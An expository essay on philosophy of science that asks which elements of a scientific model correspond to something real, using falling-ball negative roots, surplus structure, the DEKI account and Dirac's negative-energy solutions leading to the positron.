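# Which Parts of a Scientific Model Correspond to Something Real, and Why No Formal Rule Decides It

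## What it means for part of a model to have a counterpart in the world

A scientific model is a mathematical or computational structure used to represent something in the world, called its target. Epidemiologists model outbreaks, economists model national economies, and psychologists model the abilities behind test scores. Models often contain things their makers didn't intend. A physicist writes down an equation for a single process and finds that it has two solutions, or an engineer trains a neural network to make predictions and finds inside it a quantity that nobody programmed. The question is whether the extra item is real, given that the model predicts well and its maker has said what its symbols mean.

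An element of a model is any solution, variable, quantity or structure in it whose correspondence to something real is in doubt. An element's counterpart, if it has one, is the thing or property in the target that it stands for. An interpretation of the model specifies which elements have counterparts and what those counterparts are.

### Into the mathematics and back

In *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature*, the philosophers Nguyen and Frigg use a population of rabbits as an example. Suppose the rabbits come in separate generations, six months apart, and the population doubles with each generation. If n(t) is the number of rabbits in generation t, then n(t+1) = 2n(t), and two rabbits now will become 32 in two years. The target is the population, the model is a set of numbers with a doubling rule, and the interpretation is that n(t) stands for the number of rabbits.

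Otávio Bueno and Steven French divide this kind of reasoning into three steps in *Applying Mathematics* (2018), as Peressini sets out in a review of the book. In immersion, the modeller maps the physical system into a mathematical structure, taking the pair of rabbits to the number 2 and the arrival of a generation to a doubling. In derivation, the modeller works inside the mathematics and gets 32. In interpretation, the modeller maps the number 32 back to 32 rabbits. The first step already requires knowledge of the target, because somebody has to decide what counts as a rabbit and what counts as a generation before mapping them. Nguyen and Frigg conclude that nobody can give a solely mathematical account of a target.

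In an earlier statement of the three steps, Bueno and Mark Colyvan say that the third step, the mapping back, "need not be simply the inverse" of the first, the mapping in. This matters because an inverse covers only the parts of the mathematics that the first mapping reached. Counting rabbits, for example, reaches only whole numbers. But running the doubling rule backwards from two rabbits gives one rabbit in the previous generation and half a rabbit in the generation before that. The half appears only if the modeller chose a mathematical structure that includes fractions, and someone then has to decide how to treat it.

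If n is the number of rabbits in a field and a solution includes half a rabbit, the obvious course is to deny that the half has a counterpart. But a modeller who studies many fields could read n as the average number of rabbits per field, so that one half means one rabbit for every two fields. This reading gives the half a counterpart without changing the equation or its solutions. Bueno and Colyvan want to allow both moves, because people discard a negative solution when they calculate where a projectile will land, whereas the physicist Paul Dirac kept the negative solutions of his equation and was led to the positron. The philosopher Michael Weisberg asks modellers to state openly which parts of the mathematics they are mapping to which parts of the target.

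A missing counterpart is a different fault from a false prediction. After twenty years of doubling, the model gives about 2.2 trillion rabbits. That number has a counterpart, the actual number of rabbits in year twenty, but the prediction is wrong because the food would have run out long before then.

### Surplus structure

The British philosopher of physics Michael Redhead called the leftover mathematics surplus structure. *Symmetry in Intertheory Relations* (Redhead 1975) starts with a physical theory T, a collection of statements about actual states of affairs. T matches one part of a larger mathematical structure through a one-to-one correspondence that preserves all the relations. Giving the matching part the physical meaning of T, and leaving the rest of the mathematics without meaning, produces a larger, partly interpreted theory T′. Surplus structure is whatever T′ contains and T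 does not. In the rabbit model with fractions, read as a head count, the whole numbers belong to T and the fractions are surplus. *Michael Redhead* (Brown and Butterfield 2023), a memoir of his life and work, describes the notion as influential.

An element of a model can be reclassified as having a counterpart in the world. Redhead's example is the molecule, which positivists such as Wilhelm Ostwald and Ernst Mach regarded as a mere symbol in the kinetic theory of matter. Molecules acquired what he calls "a semblance of reality" only after Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski had given a quantitative account of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. By contrast, Redhead judges that the surplus structure in analytic S-matrix theory, a branch of particle physics, could not refer to anything, even though it was essential to the theory's development. If he is right,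 physicists' need for an element is poor evidence that it has a counterpart.

Redhead's definition does not provide a way to find the line. He assumes everyone has already agreed on what belongs to T, and notes that a positivist would admit only terms for observable things, while a realist might also admit theoretical terms. A realist takes a model's success as a reason to believe that some of its unobservable elements have counterparts, and so thinks there is a fact to find out. An instrumentalist treats the model as a tool for predicting observations and sees no need to settle whether its unobservable elements have counterparts.

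Bueno and French use what they call partial structures to represent cases that nobody has settled. In ordinary mathematics, a relation either holds between two objects or it does not. A partial structure divides a relation R into three parts: R1 contains the pairs for which it is known to hold, R2 the pairs for which it is known not to hold, and R3 the undecided pairs. Take a doe, a buck and a newborn, and let R be "is a parent of". There are nine ordered pairs. If an observer saw the doe give birth, the pair (doe, newborn) goes into R1. Five pairs go into R2, since no animal is its own parent and the newborn is not a parent of either adult. The remaining three go into R3: the buck may or may not be the newborn's father, and either adult may be the other's parent. A genetic test would move pairs from R3 into R1 or R2.

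The same notation can describe how a model fits its target, and Peressini aligns R3 with Redhead's surplus structure. The two overlap but aren't identical, because Redhead's term also covers elements, such as those of S-matrix theory, whose lack of a counterpart he considers settled. The notation lets people record a decision about which elements have counterparts, but it doesn't help them reach one. Bueno and French seem to accept this, writing that surplus structure "in and of itself has no heuristic force" and becomes significant only when there are relevant grounds or reasons.

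Some later philosophers use "surplus structure" more narrowly. Fletcher calls a structure surplus if it varies under the theory's symmetries, which are changes that leave the theory's laws the same. *Nomic Structure and Reduction* (2026) treats surplus structure as a relation between two theories that depends on a translation from one to the other (a functor, in category theory). The first theory has surplus structure if some equivalences in the second match none in the first.

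Suppose we describe a flat field twice, once with a marked centre point and once without. Sliding everything a metre east moves the centre point in the first description but changes nothing in the second, so the centre point is surplus relative to the second description. This definition of surplus is precise, but a person still has to choose the second description and judge that the field really has no centre. The definition also leaves out a similar kind of freedom. A blank square grid can serve as a map of a square field in any of four orientations, yet the grid contains nothing extra. *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (2025), following Clara Bradley and James Weatherall, classes this freedom as representational redundancy and warns that removing it can often mean adding structure.

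### Similarity and keys

So far a counterpart has been whatever an element "stands for", but philosophers disagree about what standing for something means. One old answer is likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) explains that any two things are alike in some respect, so on this view anything would represent anything. Ronald Giere avoids this problem by including the user in his account. A scientist uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and hypothesizes that the two are similar in stated respects and to stated degrees. On this account an element has a counterpart only if it falls under one of those respects. If the hypothesis is false, the model misrepresents its target but still represents it. The drawback is that representation then depends mostly on the scientist's intention and rather little on similarity.

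Requiring a model to have exactly the same structure as its target, rather than just resemble it, does not help much. Newton's law of gravity and the law of electrostatic attraction have the same inverse-square form, and a pendulum has the same structure as a certain electric circuit. Structure alone therefore cannot determine which of these a given model is about. The mathematician Max Newman raised a related difficulty in 1928.

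Frigg and Nguyen call their account DEKI, after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. In *Scientific Representation*, they explain it with a shipbuilder who has to choose an engine for an ocean liner and tows a 1:100 model through a tank. The model denotes the liner, much as a name denotes a person. It exemplifies resistance, meaning that it has resistance and, in a towing tank, draws attention to it. The model also has a colour, but doesn't exemplify it, because the tank test doesn't draw attention to it. A key converts the exemplified feature of the model into a feature of the ship. The shipbuilder then imputes that converted feature to the ship, and may be wrong.

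The key is where the difficulty lies. Multiplying the model's resistance by 100 gives the wrong answer, as the engineer William Froude worked out in the nineteenth century. He split resistance into friction with the water and the effort of making waves. Friction he could calculate, from a formula that he had derived by dragging planks through a tank in Torquay. For the waves he needed the model, and he found that model and ship make the same wave pattern only at different speeds, related by

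speed of model ÷ speed of ship = √(length of model ÷ length of ship).

At a scale of 1:100, the square root is one tenth, so the shipbuilder tows the model at 2 knots to learn about the liner at 20. Froude also found that at these matching speeds, wave resistance is proportional to the water each hull displaces. Displacement is proportional to volume, so the liner's wave resistance is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times the model's. Suppose the total resistance measured in the tank is 0.5 newtons, of which 0.3 is friction according to the formula. The remaining 0.2 newtons correspond to 200,000 newtons of wave resistance on the liner, whereas the naive rule would have given 20. The shipbuilder then calculates the liner's friction and adds it.

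Other keys rest on pure convention. On the map of the London Underground, red stands for the Central line, though the tunnels are not red. An element therefore does not have to resemble its counterpart. Idealised models need another kind of key. A stunt planner who wants to know how fast a car must go to jump a half-open drawbridge may calculate the path of a sphere in a vacuum, although nothing on the bridge corresponds to the vacuum. The planner can conclude that the car will follow nearly the calculated path if the real air resistance is small and the path with resistance approaches the path without it as the resistance shrinks towards zero. So an element with no counterpart can still be part of sound reasoning about the target. Nguyen and Frigg admit that scientists can rarely check every such limit, and that in practice they rely on background knowledge.

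Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI cannot separate justified inferences about a target from unjustified ones. For the question of counterparts that is a real gap, though perhaps not one that a general account of representation could fill. Nguyen and Frigg treat the key as a blank that the users of each model have to complete from what they know of their field. The user also supplies the similarities in Giere's account and the mapping back in Bueno and French's. This does not prove that a mechanical procedure could not make the same choices, but anyone who wants such a procedure will have to look outside these accounts.

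### What would count as a formal rule

A formal rule is a procedure that sorts the elements of a model into those with counterparts and those without, using no information about what the symbols stand for. A rule in the narrow sense uses only the model's equations. A rule in the wide sense may use all of the model's mathematics, including the number system, any written constraints, the symmetries and the full set of solutions. It may also use the model's fit to data, where the data are unlabeled numbers.

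A rule is formal if its verdict stays the same whenever we change what the symbols mean but keep the mathematics fixed (and, for a wide rule, the table of numbers too).

The equation x² = 9 has two solutions, 3 and −3. If x is the side of a square room with an area of nine square metres, only 3 has a counterpart. If x is the position of a lamp post along a road, measured in metres from a gate, and the lamp post is three metres from the gate, both solutions are positions where it could stand. A narrow rule gives the same answer in both cases because the equation is the same, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

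A wide rule can use more information. A table of measured rooms contains no negative sides, while a survey of lamp posts may well contain negative positions, and the rule could use that difference. Somebody could also add the constraint x > 0 to the model of the room. The constraint would then be part of the mathematics, so a wide rule could use it, but the person who added it did so because they knew that x was a length. Narrow rules therefore fail on simple examples. The case against wide rules is harder to make, and much of it depends on where the constraints came from and whether the data could have decided the matter without them.

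## The falling body and its negative time

Physics students often first meet an unwanted solution in a problem about a falling ball. Someone holds a ball 20 metres above the ground and lets go, and the student has to work out how long it takes to land. If we ignore air resistance and take the acceleration due to gravity as 10 m/s², the ball falls 5t² metres in t seconds, so its height is

y = 20 − 5t².

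The ball lands when y = 0. That gives t² = 4, so t is either 2 or −2. The student writes down 2 seconds and crosses out −2.

The student is right to cross out the negative root, because the ball was in someone's hand until t = 0, so it wasn't at ground level two seconds earlier. But teaching materials often give a broader reason. DoDEA's *Prerequisites*, part of a physics course from the US military's school system, states that a negative time in a physical problem "has no real meaning". Math for College's *Prerequisites to Numerical Methods for Solving Nonlinear Equations* gives the example of a ball that starts 420 feet above the ground, moving down at 73.33 feet per second. The roots are 3.315 and −7.870 seconds, and the text keeps 3.315 "since t > 0".

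Yet t = −2 is a meaningful time, two seconds before the release. If upward is positive, the velocity is v = −10t, so at t = −2 the formulas give a height of zero and an upward velocity of 20 m/s. A ball launched from the ground at that speed would lose 10 m/s every second, so after two seconds it would be momentarily at rest, 20 metres up. The dropped ball is in the same state when the hand lets go, and from then on the two balls would move identically. So −2 is when a ball would have to be launched from the ground to match the dropped ball's motion after release. The −7.870 in the Math for College problem has a similar meaning. A ball launched from the ground at that moment at about 180 feet per second would rise, turn, and pass the 420-foot mark at t = 0, on its way down at 73.33 feet per second.

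### Where the clock starts

*Group theoretical formulation of free fall and projectile motion* (Düztaş, 2018) distinguishes negative times from unphysical ones. The state of a falling ball at any moment is its height and velocity. For every number t, an operation φₜ turns the state at one moment into the state t seconds later. Applying φₛ and then φₜ is the same as applying φₛ₊ₜ, and φ₋ₜ undoes φₜ, so these operations form a mathematical group. Applying φₜ to a single state for every t, positive and negative, produces that state's orbit, which extends endlessly into the past and the future.

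A real fall covers only part of its orbit, from a start time to an end time. Düztaş therefore identifies a problem by one state plus an interval, and counts the points of the orbit outside the interval as unphysical. On this definition, negative time and unphysicality are "independent concepts". People confuse them because they usually start the clock when the motion starts, so everything before it gets a negative time.

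Suppose we set the clock to read zero when the dropped ball lands. The height is then −20t − 5t², the release happens at t = −2, and the whole fall takes place at negative times. At t = −1, for example, the ball is 15 metres up, and nobody would discard that result because the time is negative.

The classroom rule has some justification, because the answer to "How long does the fall take?" is a duration, and durations can't be negative. But the t in the formula is a clock reading, which is negative for any event before the moment we chose to call zero.

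### One equation, two histories

Now take a ball that is 15 metres up and moving upward at 10 m/s at t = 0. It is at ground level when

15 + 10t − 5t² = 0.

Dividing by −5 gives t² − 2t − 3 = 0, or (t − 3)(t + 1) = 0, so the roots are 3 and −1. The ball lands at t = 3. Whether t = −1 also corresponds to a real event depends on how the ball reached its position at t = 0.

Suppose a woman at the top of a 15-metre tower threw the body upward at t = 0. One second earlier it was still in her hand, so t = −1 describes nothing that happened. Now suppose instead that a man at the foot of the tower threw it upward at 20 m/s. After one second it had risen 15 metres and slowed to 10 m/s, so it passed the top of the tower at t = 0. Here t = −1 is when he threw it.

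| Time t (s) | Height (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Woman throws from the tower | Man throws from the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 20 up | Nothing: the ball is in her hand | The throw |
| 0 | 15 | 10 up | The throw | The ball passes the tower top |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | Highest point | Highest point |
| 3 | 0 | 20 down | Landing | Landing |
| 4 | −25 | 30 down | Nothing: the ball has landed | Nothing: the ball has landed |

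The equation and the initial data (15 metres, 10 m/s upward) are the same for both balls, so any rule that uses only these, however elaborate, must return the same verdict on −1 both times. But the correct verdicts differ. "Discard negative roots" gives the wrong answer for the man's ball, and "keep every root" gives the wrong answer for the woman's. A rule that returned "undecided" would avoid mistakes, but someone would then have to decide without it.

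This example goes further than the square room and the lamp post, where x stood for a length in one case and a position in the other. Here t is time and y is height in both cases, so adding the symbols' meanings to the rule would not help. Watching the ball more closely after t = 0 would not help either, because the two motions are identical from then until the landing, and the missing information is about what the ball did before t = 0.

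Even knowing that the ball started on the ground isn't enough. Suppose a balloon carries it up at a steady 10 m/s and releases it at 15 metres. The equation is the same, but the ball left the ground at t = −1.5, and at t = −1 it was already five metres up.

In Düztaş's terms, these balls share one orbit. The ball from the first problem, dropped from rest at 20 metres, shares it too if we take its release as t = 1. The balls differ in their intervals, which run from 1 to 3 for the dropped ball, from 0 to 3 for the woman's throw and the balloon, and from −1 to 3 for the man's throw.

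### What the sign can and cannot tell us

Positive times can be unphysical too. At t = 4 the formula gives a height of 15 + 40 − 80 = −25, which would put the ball 25 metres underground, although it hit the ground a second earlier. A root can also be unphysical when neither root is negative. If time is measured by a stopwatch started one second before the woman throws, with reading s, the height becomes 20s − 5s², with roots 0 and 4. The root s = 0 is still unphysical because it is the same moment as t = −1.

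Sometimes both roots are correct answers. In the University of Guelph's *Problem 2-95 Linear Kinematics*, a launcher sends a ball up at 17 m/s past a camera 5.2 metres above it, and students have to find when the ball passes the camera. The answers are 0.34 seconds, on the way up, and 3.1 seconds, on the way down.

When the unknown is a length, as with the side of the square room, a minus sign is enough to rule out a root. Suppose a rectangle has an area of three square metres and one side is two metres shorter than the other. If the longer side is x metres, then x(x − 2) = 3, which rearranges to x² − 2x − 3 = 0, the same equation as for the ball. The root 3 gives a rectangle of 3 metres by 1. The root −1 gives sides of −1 and −3, which also multiply to 3, but no rectangle can have sides of negative length.

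A displacement, like the lamp post's position, can be negative. When the woman's ball lands, its displacement from the top of the tower is −15 metres, meaning 15 metres below. A clock reading can also be negative, meaning a time before zero. We can therefore reject −1 for the rectangle just by knowing what kind of quantity the symbol stands for, but we can't reject it for the ball that way.

### Projectiles in the philosophical literature

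Bueno and Colyvan (2011), in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*, use a similar example against Christopher Pincock's mapping account, which holds that mathematics represents a physical system through a structure-preserving mapping between the two. They object that a mapping cannot by itself explain why we give physical content to some parts of the mathematics and not to others. Their example is a projectile with a known initial position and velocity, subject only to gravity. The equation for where it lands is quadratic and has two real solutions, but only one is physically significant. They say we know which one because "projectiles do not land in more than one place" and typically land forward of where they were launched.

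Both of these reasons come from experience with projectiles rather than from the quadratic, which supports the view that people choose solutions using knowledge of the target. But the reasons establish less than they may seem to. If the ball from the tower example also moves forward at a steady 5 m/s, it is x = 5t metres in front of the tower at time t, and its height is 15 + 2x − x²/5. This is zero at x = 15 and at x = −5. The ball lands 15 metres in front of the tower. Since it lands only once, −5 is not a second landing place, but it may still be a real place in the ball's history. If a man threw the ball from the ground, he stood at x = −5, five metres behind the tower.

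Rejecting a root as the answer to a question is therefore different from denying that it corresponds to something real. Bueno and Colyvan ask where the projectile lands, so they need only the root that gives the landing place, but someone asking where the projectile came from would want the other root.

Pincock's side can accommodate much of the objection. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *A Robustly Inferential Conception of the Role of Mathematics in Science*, notes that Pincock's later version of the mapping account, like Bueno and Colyvan's three-step account, allows for the intentions of the scientists who use a model. The two sides can then agree that the user contributes something the mapping does not contain, while still disagreeing about the mapping's role.

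### Should the restriction be part of the model?

A defender of formal rules can reply that the tower example leaves out part of the model. Nobody who throws a ball from a tower intends the formula to cover the time before the throw. The full model of the woman's ball is the equation with the condition t ≥ 0, and that of the man's ball is the equation with t ≥ −1. The root −1 satisfies the man's model but not the woman's, and a computer could check this without any information about what the equation describes.

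This reply is correct but limited. Düztaş also treats the interval as part of the problem's definition, and specifying it removes the ambiguity. The argument from identical equations therefore does not refute a rule that also uses the interval.

But someone has to choose the interval. The formula 15 + 10t − 5t² gives no reason to start at 0 rather than at −1 or −0.5. The modeller writes t ≥ 0 because she knows that the ball left a hand at the top of the tower at t = 0. By then she has already decided whether t = −1 corresponds to anything real, and she uses the rule only to carry out that decision. This is easy to miss in the Math for College solution, where the condition t > 0 first appears after the two roots, as the reason for keeping one of them.

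The problem remains if we use a more general condition and require y ≥ 0 for every ball, since balls do not sink into the earth. This correctly rules out t = 4 and leaves the interval from −1 to 3. That interval is right for the man's ball but too long for the woman's, because it includes the second before she threw. Applying the condition also requires knowledge of the place. If the ball drops into an open mine shaft at the foot of the tower, then at t = 4 it really is 25 metres below ground.

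Perhaps the best version of the reply is to build a fuller model that includes the force of the thrower's hand, since the formula holds only while gravity is the sole force on the ball. In the woman's case, the hand supports the ball until just before t = 0, so the fuller model puts the ball at rest at 15 metres at t = −1. This removes the root at −1 without a separate restriction. The fuller model is better physics, and it explains why the root was spurious. But the modeller still has to know when and where the hand let go, and now enters that knowledge as a force instead of as a condition on t.

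The example defeats every formal rule limited to the equation and the initial data, but not every rule that may also use measurements. Suppose a camera recorded the ball's height every half second, beginning at t = −1. The readings up to t = 0 would be about 15, 15 and 15 metres for the woman's ball, and 0, 8.75 and 15 for the man's. A program could compare the formula with these unlabelled numbers, find that it fits the early readings in only one of the two cases, and set the start of the interval accordingly, without being told about towers or hands. If the recording started at t = 0, the measurements would be the same in both cases, and neither the program nor a person with no other knowledge of the ball could tell them apart.

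A mistake about t = −1 also matters little if we only want to predict where the ball goes next, because cutting the formula off at t = 0 doesn't change any later height or velocity. Physicists could not drop the negative-energy solutions of Dirac's equation without changing its other predictions.

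## Dirac's negative-energy solutions and the positron

In 1928 the British physicist Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that holds at any speed up to that of light. Half of its solutions have negative energy, which is less energy than if there were no electron at all. Nobody had observed a free electron with negative energy, and Dirac at first put these solutions aside, much as the student crosses out −2 seconds for the dropped ball. Within six years physicists had connected them with the positron, a real particle with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge.

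### Two signs for the energy

In special relativity, the energy E of a free particle depends on its momentum p and its mass m:

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴,

where c is the speed of light. Taking the square root gives

E = ±√(p²c² + m²c⁴).

For an electron, mc² is 0.511 MeV (million electronvolts), so an electron at rest has an energy of either 0.511 or −0.511 MeV. If it moves with pc = 0.68 MeV, the formula gives 0.85 or −0.85 MeV. No momentum gives an energy between −0.511 and 0.511 MeV, because p² would have to be negative. A gap of 2mc², or 1.022 MeV, therefore separates the two branches.

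In classical physics energy changes continuously. An electron that slows down loses energy until it comes to rest at 0.511 MeV, and it can't go lower because the next values down lie in the gap between the positive and negative solutions. An electron that starts with positive energy therefore never reaches negative energy. Dirac (1928), in *The Quantum Theory of the Electron*, says that the classical theory excludes the negative solutions "arbitrarily". The exclusion is still harmless, because it doesn't change what the theory implies about positive-energy electrons.

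### An equation with four solutions

Oskar Klein and Walter Gordon had already proposed a relativistic quantum equation in 1926, based directly on the formula for E². It had negative-energy solutions too, and a second fault that seemed worse: the quantity that should have given the probability of finding the particle somewhere could come out negative. Dirac wanted an equation that contained E rather than E², because he thought only such an equation could give sensible probabilities. For motion along a line, this means writing the square root as a sum,

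E = αpc + βmc².

Squaring the right-hand side gives

α²p²c² + (αβ + βα)pmc³ + β²m²c⁴.

This equals p²c² + m²c⁴ only if α² = 1, β² = 1 and αβ + βα = 0. Ordinary numbers can't meet all three conditions, but matrices can, because with matrices αβ and βα may differ. One choice turns the energy into a table of four entries:

| | |
|---|---|
| mc² | pc |
| pc | −mc² |

The state of the electron is then a pair of numbers instead of one. The energies this matrix allows are +√(p²c² + m²c⁴) and −√(p²c² + m²c⁴). They must add up to the sum of the entries on the matrix's main diagonal, which is zero, so although Dirac had eliminated the negative probabilities, he still had a negative energy of equal size for every positive one.

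In three dimensions the smallest matrices that work are four-by-four, and the equation has four solutions for each momentum. Two have positive energy and two have negative energy, and each pair has one solution for each direction of the electron's spin (its built-in angular momentum). Physicists had previously added spin to their theory as an extra assumption, because experiments showed twice as many states in atoms as the theory allowed. Spin follows from Dirac's equation without that assumption, as do the correct strength of the electron's magnetism and the fine details of the hydrogen spectrum.

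The negative-energy solutions looked easy to discard. Dirac points out that his equation has four times as many solutions as the older non-relativistic one. Rejecting half of them as belonging to a particle of the wrong charge leaves twice as many as the older equation has, which is the number the experiments required.

### Why quantum theory could not drop them

The same paper explains why the classical exclusion fails in quantum theory. A quantum electron can jump from one energy level to another without passing through the energies in between, and give off the difference as light, as electrons in atoms do. An electron at rest could radiate 1.022 MeV and arrive at −0.511 MeV. It could then fall further, since the negative energies have no lowest value, and UCSD's physics lecture notes *"Negative Energy" Solutions* point out that it could radiate an infinite amount of energy. Dirac had also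 worked out that a negative-energy solution moves in an electric field as a positively charged particle would. The jump would therefore look like an electron suddenly changing the sign of its charge, which nobody had seen.

Physicists couldn't simply forbid the jumps either, because they need the negative-energy solutions to write down perfectly ordinary states. Take the electron with pc = 0.68 MeV, for which pc is four thirds of mc² and the allowed energies are plus and minus five thirds of mc². In the simplified equation for motion along a line, the positive-energy solution is the pair (2, 1) or any multiple of it, and the negative-energy solution is (1, −2) or any multiple. The equation also permits the state (1, 0), which is a mixture of the two:

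(1, 0) = ⅖ × (2, 1) + ⅕ × (1, −2).

By the usual rules for quantum probabilities, four fifths of this state is positive-energy and one fifth negative-energy. Without the negative solution we could write only multiples of (2, 1). In physicists' terms, the positive-energy solutions alone are not a complete set. According to the UCSD notes, any electron confined to a region of space is in a mixed state of this kind, and the negative share grows as the region shrinks.

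Klein found another difficulty in 1929. Suppose that our electron, with an energy of 0.85 MeV, meets a barrier 1 MeV high. Subtracting the barrier's height from the electron's energy leaves −0.15 MeV, which lies in the gap, so the electron's wave dies away inside the barrier, as it does in non-relativistic quantum theory. But if the barrier is 1.5 MeV high, the subtraction leaves −0.65 MeV, which the negative solutions allow. The wave then travels on through the barrier, even though a higher barrier should be more effective at stopping it. This result became known as the Klein paradox. Saunders (1991), in *The Negative-Energy Sea*, concludes more generally that even with an unchanging electric potential, the equation may have no solution made up only of positive-energy parts.

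The result most damaging to the idea of discarding the negative-energy states concerned the scattering of light. Klein and Yoshio Nishina had used Dirac's equation to derive a formula for how strongly electrons scatter light of any energy. At low energies, it has to agree with J. J. Thomson's classical formula. In 1930, Igor Tamm and Ivar Waller independently found that it does so only if the calculation includes intermediate steps in which the electron occupies negative-energy states. Without those states, the theory would have given wrong predictions for how ordinary electrons scatter light.

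Dropping the ball's negative root did no such damage. But as Redhead's example of S-matrix theory suggests, the need for the negative-energy states in these calculations did not show that the states corresponded to anything real. Dirac's equation might also have been wrong about them, and in 1928 Dirac called his theory "still only an approximation". Werner Heisenberg, in a letter of July 1928 that Saunders quotes, called the theory the saddest chapter of modern physics.

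### Protons as holes

The mathematician Hermann Weyl suggested in 1929 that the negative-energy solutions describe protons, the positively charged particles in atomic nuclei. *Observability, Unobservability and the Copenhagen Interpretation in Dirac's Methodology of Physics* (Oldofredi and Esfeld, 2019) sets out Dirac's three objections. First, if an electron could become a proton by jumping to a negative energy, electric charge would not be conserved. Second, a particle with negative energy would have less energy the faster it moved (−0.511 MeV at rest but −0.85 MeV at a momentum of 0.68 MeV/c), so it would have to absorb energy to stop, and nobody had seen such a particle. Third, ordinary electrons would attract it while it repelled them.

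Niels Bohr proposed a more drastic solution. He suspected that energy was not conserved in beta decay, the process in which a nucleus emits an electron, and in November 1929 he wrote to Dirac that the negative-energy problem might also require giving up energy conservation. Dirac replied that he would sooner give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms and electrons (Cretu 2019, *Diagnosing Disagreements*).

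Dirac's own answer relied on Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons can be in the same state. He supposed that electrons already fill nearly all the negative-energy states, which leaves an ordinary electron almost nowhere to fall. He argued that we don't notice these electrons, later known as the Dirac sea, because they are spread evenly through all of space.

If one state in the sea is empty, an electron with charge −e and an energy of, say, −0.85 MeV is missing. Removing a negative charge raises the total charge by e, and removing a negative energy raises the total energy by 0.85 MeV. The hole therefore behaves like a particle with positive charge and positive energy. Dirac knew of a similar case in atoms. When X-rays knock out an inner electron, physicists can treat the vacancy much as if it were a particle.

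A serious drawback of Dirac's idea was that every volume of space, however small, would contain infinitely many electrons, with infinite charge and infinite negative energy. Dirac presented the idea to a meeting in Bristol in September 1930, and Science News reported it in *Material Objects Seen as Holes in Space by British Scientist* (1930).

Dirac identified the holes with protons because protons were the only positive subatomic particles then known, and because he hoped to explain all matter in terms of one kind of particle. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, but he thought forces among the electrons in the sea might account for the difference.

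Two objections defeated this proposal. The first was that an electron and a hole disappear in a flash of radiation when the electron falls into the hole, so if holes were protons, the electron and the proton in a hydrogen atom could destroy each other. By March 1930 Dirac and J. Robert Oppenheimer had each calculated how often this would happen, and Tamm did the same a month later. The rate was far too high for ordinary matter to survive.

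The second objection was that a hole would have the wrong mass to be a proton. The electrons nearest the top of the sea have an energy of −0.511 MeV, so a hole's minimum energy is 0.511 MeV, the rest energy of an electron. Dirac had hoped that the forces in the sea would change this figure, but Weyl showed that the equation treats positive and negative charge alike, so the hole must have the same mass as the electron.

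Accounts differ on how much each objection influenced Dirac. The encyclopedia entry *Dirac, Paul* says he held to the proton theory for more than a year, although Bohr and most other physicists rejected it. Oldofredi and Esfeld think that conflicts with known facts, such as the stability of matter, had little effect on him, and that he gave up the theory after Pauli, Heisenberg and Weyl produced formal proofs. This contrast may be too sharp, since Dirac had done one of the annihilation calculations himself.

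Dirac (1931) interpreted the holes differently in a paper published that September. He followed Oppenheimer in assuming that all the negative-energy states are full, rather than nearly all. A hole would then be a particle unknown to experimenters, with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge, which he called an anti-electron. He did not expect anyone to find one in nature, because it would soon meet an electron and disappear, though it would last in a good vacuum. Two gamma rays of at least half a million volts each could create an anti-electron and an electron together. They would supply the roughly 1.022 MeV needed to lift an electron across the gap and leave a hole behind. He added that the available gamma rays were far too weak for experimenters to observe this.

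Dirac's equation did not change between 1928 and 1931, but his interpretation of its negative-energy solutions did. He first rejected them, then treated them as states filled by a sea of electrons in which the holes were protons, and finally decided that the holes were anti-electrons. He made each change after comparing his interpretation with other things physicists knew or had worked out, such as the exclusion principle, the conservation of charge and the stability of hydrogen.

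### Anderson's photograph

In August 1932 Carl Anderson was studying cosmic rays at the California Institute of Technology with a cloud chamber, a vessel of moist gas in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. A strong magnet bent the particles' paths. The curve of a trail showed the particle's momentum and, if he knew which way the particle had travelled, the sign of its charge. To find the direction, he put a lead plate six millimetres thick across the chamber. A particle loses energy in lead, so its trail curves more tightly after the plate.

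Anderson described his best photograph in *The Positive Electron* (1933). If the particle had the mass of an electron, it entered the lead plate with an energy of about 63 MeV and left with about 23 MeV. This loss of energy showed which way it was travelling, and the bend in its track then showed that its charge was positive. A negative electron travelling the other way could have made the same track only by gaining 40 MeV inside the lead. A proton was also implausible, because one slow enough to curve as tightly as the particle did after the plate would stop within about five millimetres, and the visible track was about ten times as long. The photograph therefore revealed a positive particle much lighter than a proton, but it did not establish that the particle's mass was exactly that of an electron.

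Dirac's theory does not seem to have guided Anderson. Yajnik (2025), in *Relativistic quantum mechanics and quantum field theory*, describes him as apparently unaware of it, and Saunders describes him as indifferent to it. On either account, he wasn't looking for the anti-electron. This makes his photograph better evidence, because an expectation of finding Dirac's particle can't have influenced how he read the track.

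Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot had already seen tracks with a positive curve but dismissed them as experimental faults. Robert Millikan, a senior colleague at Anderson's institute, at first rejected Anderson's conclusion on similar grounds. Anderson then checked whether turbulence in the gas could have bent the trail.

### One particle or two?

At this point physicists had photographed a positive particle and Dirac's theory had predicted an anti-electron, but hardly anyone connected the two. Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini, working in Cambridge, had many more photographs of positive electrons, and early in 1933 they cautiously suggested that these were the particles Dirac had predicted. Blackett later recalled that nobody had taken Dirac's theory seriously until then.

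According to Pauli, Bohr thought Blackett had merely produced "pathological photographs". In April 1933 Bohr wrote to Klein that it would take a long time to know whether positive electrons existed at all, and that he doubted Dirac's theory applied to them. Pauli told Blackett that he would not believe in the holes even if the positive electron was real.

Pauli's position was coherent, because a light positive particle need not be a hole. For a few months he favoured Walter Elsasser's proposal that the particle had whole-number spin, such as 0 or 1. A hole in a sea of electrons would need spin one half, like an electron. Pauli liked Elsasser's idea partly because a proton could then consist of a neutron and a positive electron, which might ease several puzzles about the nucleus. He also disliked a theory in which the difference between positive and negative charge came from how the world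 happened to be filled at the start rather than from its laws. By mid-July he had given up on Elsasser's idea, but he still did not accept the holes.

Cretu argues that Bohr and Pauli resisted the positron because it did not seem, in the spring of 1933, to help with the problems they were working on, above all beta decay and the structure of the nucleus, rather than out of stubbornness. A general dislike of new ideas can't explain their resistance, since Bohr was prepared to abandon the conservation of energy and Pauli had himself proposed a new particle, the neutrino.

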